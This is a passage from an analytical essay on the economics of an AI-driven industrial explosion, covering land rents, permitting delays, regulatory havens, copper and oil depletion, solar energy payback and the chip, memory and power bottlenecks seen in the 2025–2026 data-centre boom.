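However large K becomes, output can't exceed 1/0.05, or 20 times today's level. If σ is 1 instead, output is K^0.95, which has no ceiling, and landowners always receive 5% of it.

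| Capital relative to today | Output, σ = 1/2 | Landowners' share, σ = 1/2 | Output, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 6.9 times | 34% | 8.9 times |
| 100 times | 17 times | 84% | 79 times |
| 1,000 times | 19.6 times | 98% | 708 times |

Trammell and Korinek doubt that land or other natural resources will impose a hard limit in the foreseeable future. Natural resources of all kinds earn less than 5% of income, and the share isn't noticeably rising. People also use less than one five-thousandth of the energy that sunlight delivers to the Earth's surface. Trammell and Korinek therefore concentrate on the case where σ is 1, in which land slows growth but doesn't stop it.

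Growth slows gradually in that case. After a thousandfold increase in capital, each dollar of capital produces 29% less than at the start, so growth that began at 59% a year would still be roughly 40%. Growth would eventually settle at the rate of technological progress divided by the land share. With progress of 1% a year and a land share of 5%, that is 20% a year. The same progress supports growth of only about 1.5% today, when capital earns a third of income and the supply of workers is fixed.

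The small share of income going to natural resources is good evidence about the first few doublings but weaker evidence about the eighth. Companies can easily avoid expensive land while cheap land is available, and nobody has observed an economy that has used up its cheap land. σ might fall as cheap land runs out.

Long before growth stopped, rising rents would change who got rich. High rent doesn't in itself prevent construction, since the builder pays it to the landowner. But the field might become worth more than the brick factory and all its machines. Shulman, in the 80,000 Hours interview, expects that many old capital goods could lose value relative to natural resources. Workers would do worse. Trammell and Korinek find that building more machines lowers wages if machines are perfect substitutes for people and land is limited.

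Some of what looks like land rent is the price of permission to build. Shulman notes that homes in New York and San Francisco sell for several times what they cost to build, mainly because the law prevents people from building more. A farm on the edge of such a city can become far more valuable the day the council rezones it, although the land itself has not changed.

### How long permission takes

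The best American data on permitting times are for federal environmental review. Under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970, a federal agency must study the effects of a major project before approving or funding it, and for the largest projects it must write an environmental impact statement. The White House Council on Environmental Quality found that the statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took 4.5 years on average. The median was 3.5 years, and a quarter took more than six.

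Most factories and solar farms avoid this process because they stand on private land and need no major federal approval. Only 3% of American capacity in large solar farms, onshore wind and geothermal power is on federal land, according to the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL). Developers on private land mainly need permission from states, counties and cities.

The time it takes to get local permission varies too much for a single national figure to be very useful. An unopposed industrial rezoning commonly takes several months, because the planning commission and the council must both consider it in public. If neighbours object, it can take years or fail.

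Long power lines face the worst permitting delays because they cross many jurisdictions and often federal land. Planning for SunZia, a line of about 550 miles from New Mexico to Arizona, began in 2006. The federal government approved a route in 2015 and a revised one in 2023, and construction started that year. The developer expected construction to take only about three years. TransWest Express, a line meant to carry wind power from Wyoming towards California, also spent about fifteen years getting permission.

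These delays matter for an automated economy because electricity is already one of the slowest sectors to expand. A company can avoid some of them by generating power on its own site, but a country would still face them if it wanted to move power from its deserts to its existing cities and factories.

### Attempts to speed it up

In 2023, Congress set a two-year deadline for environmental impact statements. A July 2025 budget law let developers pay 125% of the cost of a review in return for a one-year deadline.

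The Supreme Court made environmental reviews harder to challenge in May 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. The case concerned an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. Federal regulators had approved it in 2021 after a review of more than 3,600 pages, but an appeals court overturned the approval in 2023, partly because the review included too little about extra drilling and refining. The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0. It held that courts should defer to agencies on how much to study, and that agencies don't have to examine the effects of separate projects at either end of the line.

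The House of Representatives passed a broader bill, the SPEED Act, by 221 votes to 196 in December 2025 and sent it to the Senate. The bill would narrow what reviews must cover and give opponents 150 days to sue, instead of up to six years in many cases.

None of these measures would rezone the manufacturer's field. State reforms can do more for ordinary factories. In June 2025 California exempted advanced manufacturing from its environmental review law on land already zoned for industry. Congress made a similar exception in 2024 for some federally subsidized chip factories. Both cases suggest that legislators will set rules aside for an industry they badly want, but neither exemption covered construction in general.

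### Tesla in Shanghai and near Berlin

Tesla built similar factories in two countries at about the same time, which allows a rough comparison. In Shanghai, it signed an agreement with the city government in July 2018 and bought the land in October. Construction took about a year, and the first cars reached customers less than eighteen months after the agreement.

Tesla announced a factory near Berlin in November 2019 and soon applied for its main environmental permit. Brandenburg's state government granted the permit in March 2022, after objections about water supplies and wildlife. Tesla delivered the factory's first cars later that month, about 28 months after the announcement.

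Permission for the German factory took two years, yet the factory opened only about eight months after Tesla's target of summer 2021, and the pandemic may account for some of that delay. The state gave Tesla a series of provisional permits, so the company could build while officials were still considering the application. Tesla would have had to tear everything down if they had refused.

Other countries could copy provisional permits without weakening their environmental standards. But many companies would hesitate to spend billions before a final decision, and a local government might find it difficult to refuse final approval for a huge factory that was already built.

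### Delays and quotas

Like other planning, permit applications can start early if companies can predict their needs. If the economy is growing at 59% a year and permits take two years, companies must apply for about 3.3 times as much capacity as they are currently starting to build. With a 4.5-year wait, they must apply for 14 times as much. These are large bets on future demand, but an unused permit costs much less than an unused factory.

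If full automation arrived suddenly, companies would have to wait for the whole approval process before building on the first round of new sites, unless they used land where they already had permission to build. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* does not include this delay in its growth rates.

A limit on how much can be approved each year slows growth more than a delay in approval does. EIA reports that developers plan to add 43.4 GW of large solar farms in 2026, which would enlarge the existing 143 GW of capacity by about 30%. Suppose officials never approved more than 43.4 GW in a year. Even with cheap robots, capacity would take 3.3 years to double, another 6.6 years to double again and 13 more years for the third doubling.

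Such a limit could arise unintentionally, because planning offices have few staff and councils meet infrequently. AI could check applications as quickly as companies wrote them, but hearings, elections and court cases would still proceed at human speed.

If companies could not get approval for new sites, they would have to build on existing ones, and the age and condition of the buildings there would affect how soon they did so. Rules can also give owners a reason to keep old plants. American clean-air law, for example, sets stricter standards for new factories and power stations than for many old ones, and major changes to an old plant can bring it under the stricter standards. The claim that building turnover sets the pace of automation is therefore most plausible in places that approve almost no new sites.

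### The case that rules will set the pace

The economist Eli Dourado argued in 2023 that AI might do little for economic growth, because rules hold back several of the largest industries more than a lack of intelligence does. Housing is expensive mainly because of restrictions on land use. Companies know how to build power stations and transport links, but struggle to get them approved. Computers, the internet and smartphones didn't solve these problems, and productivity grew slowly while these technologies spread.

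Dourado once expected the internet to end American estate agents' control over home sales. Buyers can now browse every listing on their phones, but most still pay agents much as they did before. On this view, better technology doesn't displace an arrangement that the law and powerful interests protect. Dourado expects AI to produce an enormous amount of media, but media make up only about 2% of the world economy.

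The argument is strongest for power lines and railways, which need permission in many places at once and can't be built elsewhere. It is weaker for housing, because industry can grow without new homes. Rules aren't the only cause of slow construction, and capable robots could deal with some of the other causes.

Dourado was writing about AI in the near term, when its benefits might amount to cheaper designs and faster paperwork. A council that turns down a warehouse today loses some jobs and tax revenue. Full automation would make the loss larger. If allowing construction would make people several times richer within a decade, more voters would presumably want to change the rules.

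### Why one permissive country might be enough

Shulman accepts that rich countries restrict building at a high cost, but doesn't expect this to prevent very fast growth. Some places, such as China and Dubai, already allow construction on a huge scale. Shulman imagines that the United States forbids automated industry while the United Arab Emirates allows it and becomes a hundred times richer. A government with that opportunity would try hard to attract builders. Other governments would then relax their rules, partly to share in the wealth and partly for fear of the military power it would bring.

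Binder applies the same reasoning within the United States, where builders could move to another state. There are already signs of this. Texas accounts for 40% of the large-scale solar capacity that developers plan to add in 2026, compared with 6% for California, according to the EIA. Texas also has more open land, so rules explain only part of the difference.

Nuclear power is the usual counterexample, because it was promising too and regulation stopped it in much of the world. Shulman thinks the comparison fails because nuclear power offered too little to the countries that allowed it. France gets much of its electricity from reactors at low cost, but it couldn't sell that electricity to the whole world, and the power wasn't ten times cheaper than power from coal or gas. Countries that rejected reactors paid somewhat more for electricity and had dirtier air, but they didn't fall far behind.

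Automated industry could grow inside one permissive country, which could then export its products, including more machines. It would also matter for war. No country lost the Cold War for lack of nuclear power stations, but every great power either built nuclear weapons or relied on an ally that had them. Shulman thinks automated industry would combine some of the military appeal of those weapons with far larger economic benefits than civilian reactors offered. Nuclear power is therefore a poor comparison, and so are genetically modified crops, for much the same reasons.

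This is a good argument against assuming that San Francisco's building rules will apply everywhere. It is less convincing about timing, because even a country that allows construction needs much more than permission to build.

### What a haven would need

Even a small country might have enough land, at least at first. The UAE covers about 84,000 square kilometres. At the densities that Lopez and colleagues use, solar farms that matched American electricity output would cover about 56,000 of these. Factory sites on the American scale would take another 11,500, by the generous estimate above. The UAE could just about hold an industrial base the size of America's. If it became a hundred times richer, its economy would be nearly twice as large as America's is now, so it would need another source of power or have to build at sea. Australia and Canada have much more room, with only two or three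 people per square kilometre.

A small country would also start with little industry. The UAE's economy is slightly under 2% of the size of America's, so investing half of its output would provide about 1% of American output a year. By the earlier formula for a small automated sector, it would then take 8.7 years at 60% growth to match the American economy, even if the UAE could buy every machine it needed. A country the size of the United States that put 13% of its output into automation could start four years later and have as much automated industry by the same date. Large countries would therefore have some time to watch before they had to follow, though foreign investment in the haven would shorten it.

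The haven would have to import many of those machines, along with its AI chips and perhaps the AI systems themselves, so other governments could block its automated industry by refusing to export them. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips, and in 2026 it temporarily placed export controls on Claude Fable 5, an AI model made by Anthropic, days after its release, as Binder notes. A government that banned automated industry at home could use such controls to try to prevent it everywhere else. That would become harder once several countries could make chips and train capable models.

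A small country about to outproduce its neighbours might alarm them enough to provoke a blockade or an attack. Until it had built its own defences, it would depend on a stronger ally, which could demand a say in how fast it grew. The most likely havens may therefore be large countries, or small ones that a large country chooses to support.

Large countries also have groups that oppose change. American dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts went on strike in October 2024, partly over automation, and the contract that followed keeps a ban on fully automated terminals. Chinese ports had opened highly automated terminals years earlier, but competition from them did little to weaken the American ban, because cargo for New York can't go through Shanghai. Incumbents can resist change longest where customers have no alternative. A car factory has much less protection, since its customers can buy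 cars elsewhere.

AI might not settle these disputes quickly either. Shulman suggests that cheap AI lawyers would help companies with the paperwork, and that AI advisers could help officials and voters adapt. But opponents would have cheap lawyers too, so a residents' group that can't afford to challenge a factory today could file hundreds of detailed objections, and courts would have to change their procedures to handle them.

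Authoritarian governments can more easily override such objections. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss whether these governments might have a structural advantage in industrial growth, and whether one could lose the race to develop advanced AI but still win the race to build industry with it. If democracies believed this, they might issue permits faster out of fear, as Shulman's argument predicts.

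### Choosing to go slowly

Countries might also hold back growth on purpose. Rob Wiblin, who conducted the 80,000 Hours interview, points out that people tend to want more safety as they get richer. After a few doublings, they would have more to lose and would be living through bewildering change. Better technology might help governments check that their rivals were keeping to an agreement.

Shulman agrees that the fastest possible growth would be dangerous. Elections every four or five years would be far too infrequent, as if a British prime minister elected in 1800 had governed through the whole Industrial Revolution. Even people who strongly favour growth might prefer an economy that doubled every year to one that doubled every month.

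But Shulman doubts that countries would restrict growth severely for long, since voters would want the medical advances growth could bring. The great powers would also have to agree to the restrictions. A country can ban nuclear power on its own, but if it limits automated industry alone, it has to worry about how fast its rivals are growing. Binder adds that even if the United States and China stopped, they would have to prevent every other country from acquiring the robots and AI systems.

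Enforcement might be easier at first, while a few governments still controlled the supply of advanced chips. An agreement that slowed growth from 59% to 30% a year would also restrict its members much less than a ban. They could still double their industry every 2.3 years, so they would have less reason to cheat.

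## Materials, energy and specialised equipment

A manufacturer with a site and a permit still needs steel for the frame, copper for the wiring, electricity and machines. If the old factories stay open, nearly all of the material has to be new, because a building in use yields no scrap. Most metals are plentiful in the Earth's crust, but mines, smelters and power stations can supply only a limited amount each year, and enlarging them takes time.

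### What a second capital stock would weigh

Researchers at Israel's Weizmann Institute of Science estimate that everything people had built by 2020 contained about 550 billion tonnes of concrete and 39 billion tonnes of metal, mostly steel. The table compares the material in use with what the world makes in a year. (The concrete figure assumes that 4 billion tonnes of cement a year makes about 30 billion tonnes of concrete.)

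| Material | In use | World output per year | Years of current output needed to double the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | about 35 billion tonnes | 1.9 billion tonnes | 18 |
| Concrete | 550 billion tonnes | 30 billion tonnes | 18 |
| Copper | 800 million tonnes | 23 million tonnes | 35 |

The copper figures come from *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which assumes that nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use. The copper industry puts the share at about two thirds, which would shorten the 35 years to 23. All three times are slightly too short, because some of each year's output only replaces what wears out.

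Faster growth would require much more copper than mines produce today. If the first doubling of the economy took four and a half years, the middle of Binder's range, and the copper stock doubled with it, mines would have to produce an average of 178 million tonnes a year. That is nearly eight times today's output, or five times if the industry's lower estimate of the stock is right. At 59% growth, mines would have to produce 470 million tonnes in the first year, twenty times today's output.

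Demolition wouldn't solve this, because copper stripped from an old factory can wire a new one, but the total amount in use stays the same. That is partly why scrapping old capital saves only a few months in Binder's model of the transition.

An automated economy wouldn't have to copy everything, though. A lot of copper is in the wiring and pipes of homes, and factories can multiply without more homes. Binder's fastest-growing economy also has a much larger metals industry than today's. Heavy demand for metal is therefore a serious objection to a fast start, but a weak one to fast growth in the long run.

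### Poorer ores

Miners usually take rich, accessible ore first. The average grade of mined copper ore, meaning the share of it that is copper, has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5% today. At 0.5%, a mine has to dig and crush 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of copper, and halving the grade would double that to 400 tonnes.

Binder assumes that the capital a mine needs rises in proportion to the rock it processes:

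capital per tonne of copper, relative to today = today's grade / new grade

If the copper stock doubled, miners would have to use ore containing about 0.37% copper, and each extra tonne of copper would need 1.4 times as much mining capital as now. With a fivefold stock, the ore would contain 0.25% copper and each extra tonne would need twice as much capital as now. With a tenfold stock, the figures would be 0.15% and 3.3 times.

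Estimates fall on both sides of this assumption, but fairly close to it. Across 34 metals, halving the ore grade raises energy use over the whole supply chain by only about 50%, because smelting takes the same energy whatever the grade of the original ore. For mining and milling alone, energy use rises faster than the formula predicts, because poorer ores need finer grinding.

| Metal | Mining capital per tonne in an economy twice today's size | Five times | Ten times |
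|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 1.0 times today's | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Aluminium | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Lithium | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Copper | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Nickel | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Dysprosium | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

Iron hardly gets more expensive because the worst ores in use still contain about half as much iron as the best. Dysprosium is at the other extreme, because miners would have to dig up 50 to 100 times as much of other rare-earth elements to get it. It makes up 2% to 4% of the heat-resistant magnets in many compact electric motors. Motors can use ordinary ferrite magnets instead, but these are only about a tenth as strong by the usual measure, which matters much more in a robot's wrist than in a pump bolted to a factory floor.

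The cost of copper rises smoothly only until the ore grade falls to around 0.1%, which geologists call the mineralogical barrier. Above the barrier, copper forms separate mineral grains, which a mill can free by crushing the rock and then float off. Below it, single copper atoms sit inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and extracting them means breaking down the rock chemically, which takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Iron and aluminium are too common to have such a barrier, but gold and silver have one. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates that getting today's output of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire world economy produces.

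The last column of the table is doubtful for copper. A tenfold stock would need another 7.2 billion tonnes, or 4.8 billion using the industry's lower estimate of copper in use. The US Geological Survey estimates that about 5 billion tonnes remain in the ground in conventional deposits, most of it undiscovered. Binder accepts that the extrapolation probably stops holding at about this point.

### What depletion does to growth

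Depletion of metals would barely slow an automated economy, because mining them uses so little of its capital. Binder multiplies the capital needs of each kind of mining and recalculates the maximum growth rate. The rate is 79% a year with the original capital needs and no construction lags.

| Kind of mining that becomes costlier | Growth with twice the capital | Five times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
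| Copper, nickel, lead and zinc | 79% | 78% | 77% |
| Iron, gold, silver and other ores | 78% | 75% | 71% |
| Oil and gas | 73% | 58% | 41% |
| All mining, including coal and stone | 70% | 50% | 32% |

Even if copper and the materials near it in the table needed ten times as much capital, growth would fall by only two percentage points. This assumes that miners can get more metal by buying more machines, which is reasonable for the first two doublings. At the barrier, however, no realistic number of machines would be enough.

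Oil is the exception. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels, and current technology could recover about 1,500 billion more. Binder estimates that a third of past consumption, some 500 billion barrels, went into building today's capital stock. A second stock of the same size would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including the fuel for ordinary transport and heating in the meantime. An economy five times as large would need at least 2,500 billion, far more than current technology could recover.

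The rate of oil extraction would become a limit before the size of the reserves did. The world pumps about 36 billion barrels a year. Using 700 to 1,000 billion in four and a half years would require four to six times that rate, and the extra oil would come from expensive sources. A barrel from an onshore field in the Middle East costs about $27 to produce, compared with $65 from oil sands and $90 in the Arctic.

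Natural gas would last longer, since people have used only about 16% of it, and coal could power many doublings. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* points out that companies already turn gas and coal into liquid fuel, though on a small scale. But burning enough coal to power an industrial explosion would be catastrophic for the climate.

### How long a mine takes to open

Large mines that opened between 2010 and 2019 took more than 16 years on average from discovery to first production, according to the International Energy Agency. Exploration and feasibility studies took about twelve and a half years, construction planning nearly two, and construction about two and a half.

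During the long first stage, a company drills many holes to map the ore, tests ways of separating the metal, designs the mine, applies for permits and looks for money. AI could choose better places to drill and produce a new design overnight, and robots could drill around the clock. Often, though, the project sits idle because the owner is waiting for a better price. A boom in demand would end that wait even without AI.

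The Simandou iron deposit in Guinea shows that geology may account for little of the delay in opening a mine. The mining company Rio Tinto got its first exploration licence there in 1997, and the first ore left by ship in late 2025. Disputes over who owned the rights and who would pay for a port and a railway of more than 600 km took up most of the years between. By contrast, drillers found the Kakula copper deposit in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2016, and the underground mine there produced its first copper in May 2021, though its developers had the advantage of having already spent years exploring a neighbouring deposit.

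Robots would help less with some of the digging. A mine shaft is typically dug at a few metres a day, and only a few machines fit at the bottom, so adding more robots would not speed up the work. At three metres a day, a 1,000-metre shaft takes about eleven months. An open-pit mine has more room for machines, but it may have to remove a great deal of waste rock before reaching ore.

Companies wouldn't need to discover more copper at first. Reserves, the ore they could mine profitably now, contain about 980 million tonnes of the metal, enough to double the stock once. Companies could explore for the second doubling's copper during the first. But a mine that took as long to develop as Kakula did would open just as Binder's first doubling was ending, too late to supply the copper for it. Binder's estimates of delay include time for building and starting up a mine, but not for permits. Copper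 could therefore make the first doubling slower than in the model.

Aluminium can replace copper in cables, motors and transformers. It conducts 61% as well as copper for the same cross-section and has a third of the density, so an aluminium cable that carries the same current needs 1.6 times the cross-section but weighs about half as much. Most overhead power lines already use aluminium. Motors and transformers with aluminium windings are about 1.3 times as large, which would be a problem in few factories.

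If aluminium replaced all the new copper in a first doubling of four and a half years, smelters would have to make about 90 million tonnes more aluminium each year, which would more than double world output. At 15 megawatt-hours a tonne, this would use about 1,300 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, around 4% of what the world generates. The shortage would shift from copper ore to smelters and power plants, which robots could probably build faster than deep mines.

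### Energy payback time

A power station's energy payback time is how long it takes to generate as much energy as went into building it. For today's large solar farms it is about a year. A farm that lasts 25 years therefore generates many times the energy used to build it, but in an economy that doubles every year or two, only the output from the first year or two matters much.

Suppose solar farms supply all the energy, and their number grows at a rate g. If each farm has a payback time of T years, then building the new ones takes this share of the output of those already running:

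share of energy used for expansion = g × T

| Growth of the solar fleet | Payback time of 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 1.5% | 3% | 6% |
| 30% a year | 15% | 30% | 60% |
| 59% a year | 30% | 59% | 118% |

In the last cell, the fleet would need more energy than it produced, so it could not grow that fast without another source of power. With a payback time of one year, 59% growth leaves two fifths of the energy for everything else.

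Delays make this worse. If builders use the energy an average of six months before a farm starts generating, the fleet that has to supply it is a quarter smaller, and the share rises from 59% to 79%.

Fast growth also lengthens the panels' energy payback time, because the factories that make them take energy to build. Suppose a factory takes 100 gigawatt-hours to build and uses 500 a year to make panels. Spread over 20 years, the construction energy adds only 1% to the energy needed to make each panel. But in an economy growing at 59% a year, the average factory is only 1.7 years old. For each factory in use, the economy uses 59 gigawatt-hours a year to build new ones, which adds 12%.

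### Growth without fossil fuels

*The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how fast an automated economy could grow if it ran entirely on electricity from a single clean source. It assumes that one unit of electricity replaces three units of energy from fuel, because electric motors waste much less energy than engines. This substitution raises total electricity demand by 42%. The table uses 2030 cost projections from the US government's renewable energy laboratory and leaves out construction lags.

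| Power supply | Maximum growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Today's mix | 79% a year | 0.9 years |
| Today's mix, with oil and gas needing five times the capital | 58% | 1.2 years |
| Solar without storage | 68% | 1.0 years |
| Wind | 65% | 1.1 years |
| Nuclear | 50% | 1.4 years |
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 45% | 1.5 years |

At 2023 costs, solar with batteries supports growth of only 37%.

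These results suggest that 59% is too high for an economy that gives up fossil fuels. Binder's 59% estimate doubles the capital needs of mining to allow for poorer ores and a cleaner grid, which lowers growth before lags from 79% to 70%. Modelling the solar grid explicitly lowers it to 45%. With the same lags as in the 59% estimate, growth on solar power and batteries would be roughly 40%, a doubling time of 1.7 years. In a later article, Binder also puts the doubling time of an electrified economy closer to two years than one. At 40% growth, old structures would still fall to half of the total in about 1.6 years, so the slower growth adds little support to the argument that slow building turnover limits automation.

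Even 40% may be optimistic, because four hours of battery storage won't last through the night. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* raised this objection, and Binder agreed. Some plants could run only in daylight, but the economy would then need more of them to produce the same output. Others, such as furnaces and chip factories, can't easily shut down every evening.

Better solar technology could raise the limit again. Most of the material in a solar panel is there to protect it for decades. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* describes a design for a plastic solar film, about a quarter heavier than ordinary office paper, that would lie on the ground and last a year. The whole system, including the factories, panels, storage and 1,000 km of power line, could double in 16 days. It would take about a month if the factories were as capital-intensive as today's.

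Nobody has built this system. Its solar cells use perovskites, which manufacturers don't yet make at scale, and a catalyst in its batteries has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. The design is good evidence that physics allows much faster expansion, but it gives little evidence about the first few years. Even if energy were completely free, Binder's growth rate without lags or the costs of human presence would rise only from 115% to about 150%, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth.

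### Whether chip factories would be the first limit

One commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* was unconvinced by Binder's argument that chips make up too little of the capital stock to limit growth. The commenter thought the important question was whether a huge increase in spending could quickly enlarge a very complex industry whose equipment takes a long time to make, and that chips might become the bottleneck at the fourth doubling, if not at the first.

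Carmakers' experience in 2021 supports the commenter. They built millions fewer cars than planned because they couldn't get enough chips, many of which cost only a few dollars. An input can be a tiny share of costs and still stop production if nobody can make more of it quickly. The economy can afford to expand the supply of such a low-cost input, but doing so may take too long.

Binder's reply and the 59% estimate are mainly about an economy that has already adjusted to fast growth. Neither rules out a serious chip shortage in the early years, when the whole world depends on the few dozen advanced lithography machines that ASML makes each year.

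How serious a chip shortage would be depends mostly on how much computing an AI worker needs. The central estimate in *The AI Industrial Explosion* is that an eight-chip server could run about 30 robots at once. The 20 million robots in Binder's fourth year would then need about 5.3 million chips. Chipmakers already sell millions of AI chips a year, so robots alone wouldn't overwhelm them, though AI systems doing engineering and office work would need chips too. If robots needed 100 times as much computing, which is within the plausible range, the same fleet would need 530 million chips, and chips could easily run short before steel or electricity. Binder accepts that computing costs 1,000 times higher would be a strong drag on growth, but expects those costs to fall enough to end the drag before long.

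Another commenter asked whether the worry was about all chips or only the most advanced. Only the most advanced chips need ASML's best machines. Factories can make older kinds with simpler equipment, which is much easier to produce in quantity. Older chips are good enough for most of the motor controllers and sensors in a robot, and they can also run AI models, though this takes more chips and more electricity. A shortage of advanced chips would therefore make robots more expensive to run before it stopped anyone from using them.

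New chip factories would be slow to relieve a shortage, even once built. An advanced chip spends about 90 days in production, according to the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Binder assumes that AI could cut this to 30, but engineers would still have to run repeated batches to find out why many of the first chips were faulty. If each correction took a month to test, six rounds would take half a year. Steelworks and solar farms have much less of this problem, so chips are the most likely of these inputs to fall behind in a sudden boom.

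## What the data-centre boom shows about which constraint binds first

Chips, electricity and building permits are already scarce for AI data centres. Technology companies have been building these centres as fast as they can since 2023, and will pay a great deal to finish one a few months sooner. The boom is the closest thing so far to a test of what delays new capacity when money is plentiful.

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together invested more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, as Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Follow the CAPEX*. That was 84% more than a year earlier, though some of the increase reflects higher prices, especially for memory chips. They expect to spend $720–740 billion in all of 2026.

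The industry measures a data centre by the electrical power it can draw. In *Datacenters 2027*, Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) count 60 GW under construction and forecast that more than 50 GW will open in 2027, about as much as the world had built by the end of 2024. About 38 GW of that would be in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. The investor Brad Gerstner expects a total of about 25 GW. That looks too low, because just 40 campuses already have more than 24 GW at an advanced stage of construction.

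These forecasts come from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the industry to investors and companies. It tracks sites through satellite images and local permit filings, so its figures should be more reliable than a count of press releases, but they are hard for outsiders to check. Much of the evidence on delays comes from the same firm.

### Old factories, new sites and tents

Companies have built new data centres, mostly from scratch, without waiting for old buildings to wear out, and existing data centres have kept running. In October 2026 the United States had 181 sites under construction and another 539 planned, according to *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026).

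Earlier data centres made more use of old industrial sites, as Dwarkesh Patel and Romeo Dean (2025) describe in *Thoughts on the AI buildout*. Companies took over power equipment from closed steel mills, car factories and an aluminium plant. Today's campuses are much larger, and their builders compete for the same few inputs.

In the best-known recent conversion, Elon Musk's company xAI moved into a disused Electrolux appliance factory in Memphis in 2024 and, by its own account, had 100,000 AI chips working in 122 days. The factory was only about ten years old, so xAI got a huge modern hall without the columns every few metres that a brick mill would have. The local grid couldn't supply enough power at first, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers. It ran many of them without air permits, arguing that temporary turbines didn't need any. The county granted a permit for 15 of them in July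 2025.

The cloud company Nebius is also reusing an old site, a former Bridgestone tyre plant in Béthune, France, which avoids some of the construction and permitting that a new site would need. Hut 8, a former bitcoin miner, is converting its land and power connections to AI use. In these cases the existing sites saved builders time, and the power connection was often worth more than the building.

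At least one building was an obstacle, but it was new. SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 1* reports that Meta demolished a data centre still under construction because its design supplied too little power for densely packed AI computers. Meta then replaced it with one of a different design.

Meta has also tried housing data halls in tents instead of permanent buildings. The tents on its campus in New Albany, Ohio, have aluminium frames and fabric covers, and each is about 125,000 square feet, according to *The Wild Wild West Of LEGO Datacenters* (Bontigui, Wen and Ontiveros, 2026). Meta announced the plan in July 2025, and satellite pictures showed eight tents standing by April 2026. The first five permanent buildings on the campus had taken two to three years. The tents won't last as long, but accepting a shorter life is sensible when speed is so valuable.

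A tent only shortens one stage of the work, however. Bontigui and colleagues give these times for a conventional 50-megawatt hall:

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Groundworks | 4–6 months |
| Structure and shell | 2.5–4.5 months |
| Installing power and cooling equipment | 7–11 months |
| Testing | 3–8 months |

A data-centre project usually takes 12 to 13 months to get permits and then another 18 to 24 months to complete. Replacing the building with a tent that went up overnight would save only about three and a half months.

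In 2025, the developer DataOne planned to deliver the first 50 megawatts of a New Jersey data centre in four months, using factory-made walls. The shell went up very quickly, but late deliveries and slow installation stretched the project to ten or eleven months, according to Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*. That was still very fast for the industry.

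Builders save more time by having factories assemble the power and cooling equipment as well. Bontigui and colleagues estimate that this cuts construction to between 12 and 18 months and costs about 8% less than doing all the work on site. For an owner who has already bought the chips, opening a 50-megawatt hall eight months sooner is worth about $200 million, nearly a third of what the hall costs to build.

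The owner gains nothing, though, if the finished hall has no electricity or chips. On the evidence so far, chips and memory have limited the boom as a whole the most, followed by electricity. Shortages of skilled workers have mainly raised costs, and local opposition has stopped little construction yet.

### Chips and memory

A builder who can't get a grid connection in Virginia can try Texas, but moving doesn't help with a worldwide shortage of chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes how the shortage has shifted from one component to another. In late 2024 and early 2025, the scarcest step was advanced packaging, which joins processors to their memory. TSMC expanded its packaging lines during 2025 and that shortage eased, but memory then became the bottleneck. All three major memory suppliers have sold nearly everything they can make, and Epoch AI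 expects the shortage to last through 2027.

Processors are also scarce. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, report that demand for TSMC's "N3" process, which most new AI chips use, exceeds its factories' capacity. TSMC can't install more machines because it has run out of cleanroom, the dust-free space they work in. Chiam and colleagues expect it to take about two years to build enough. So one of the tightest limits on the boom is partly a shortage of new buildings, not a delay in replacing old ones.

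AI companies responded by outbidding other customers, which can redirect existing production within months. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI will use just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027, with phones and personal computers getting the rest. If TSMC switched a quarter of the N3 wafers meant for phones in 2026 to AI, it could make about 700,000 more of Nvidia's newest chips, provided there was enough memory for them. Customers have reportedly also offered to pay for new memory production lines, including the lithography machines, but new production takes years.

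Part of the delay was avoidable, because TSMC could have started building earlier if it had believed in the demand sooner. The boom began in late 2022, yet TSMC's yearly investment didn't exceed its previous peak until 2025. Lack of money wasn't the reason. Patel and Dean calculate that Nvidia's 2025 earnings alone could pay for TSMC's investment over the previous three years.

In some places, data-centre capacity arrives after the chips. In October, Microsoft cut its planned 2026 spending by $5 billion because capacity it had ordered from other companies was late, according to Fitzgerald. SemiAnalysis' analysts don't fully agree on when chips become the main constraint. Chiam and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that they already were, while Ontiveros and colleagues wrote in October that they might become so in 2027 or 2028. The chip analyst Dylan Patel, a co-author of the October article,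 argues that the ultimate limit is the machines that make chips, rather than power or buildings, according to Web Directions' *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*.

### Electricity

The wait for a large grid connection has reached seven to ten years in several American metropolitan areas, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. Speculation makes the queues longer. In April 2026 the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, was considering connection requests for more than 410 GW, nearly five times the state's record demand of about 85 GW. Knuhtsen and colleagues judge that 311 GW of this came from data centres that will probably never exist. Speculative requests slowed after Texas began requiring a fee of at least $100,000 and proof that applicants controlled their sites.

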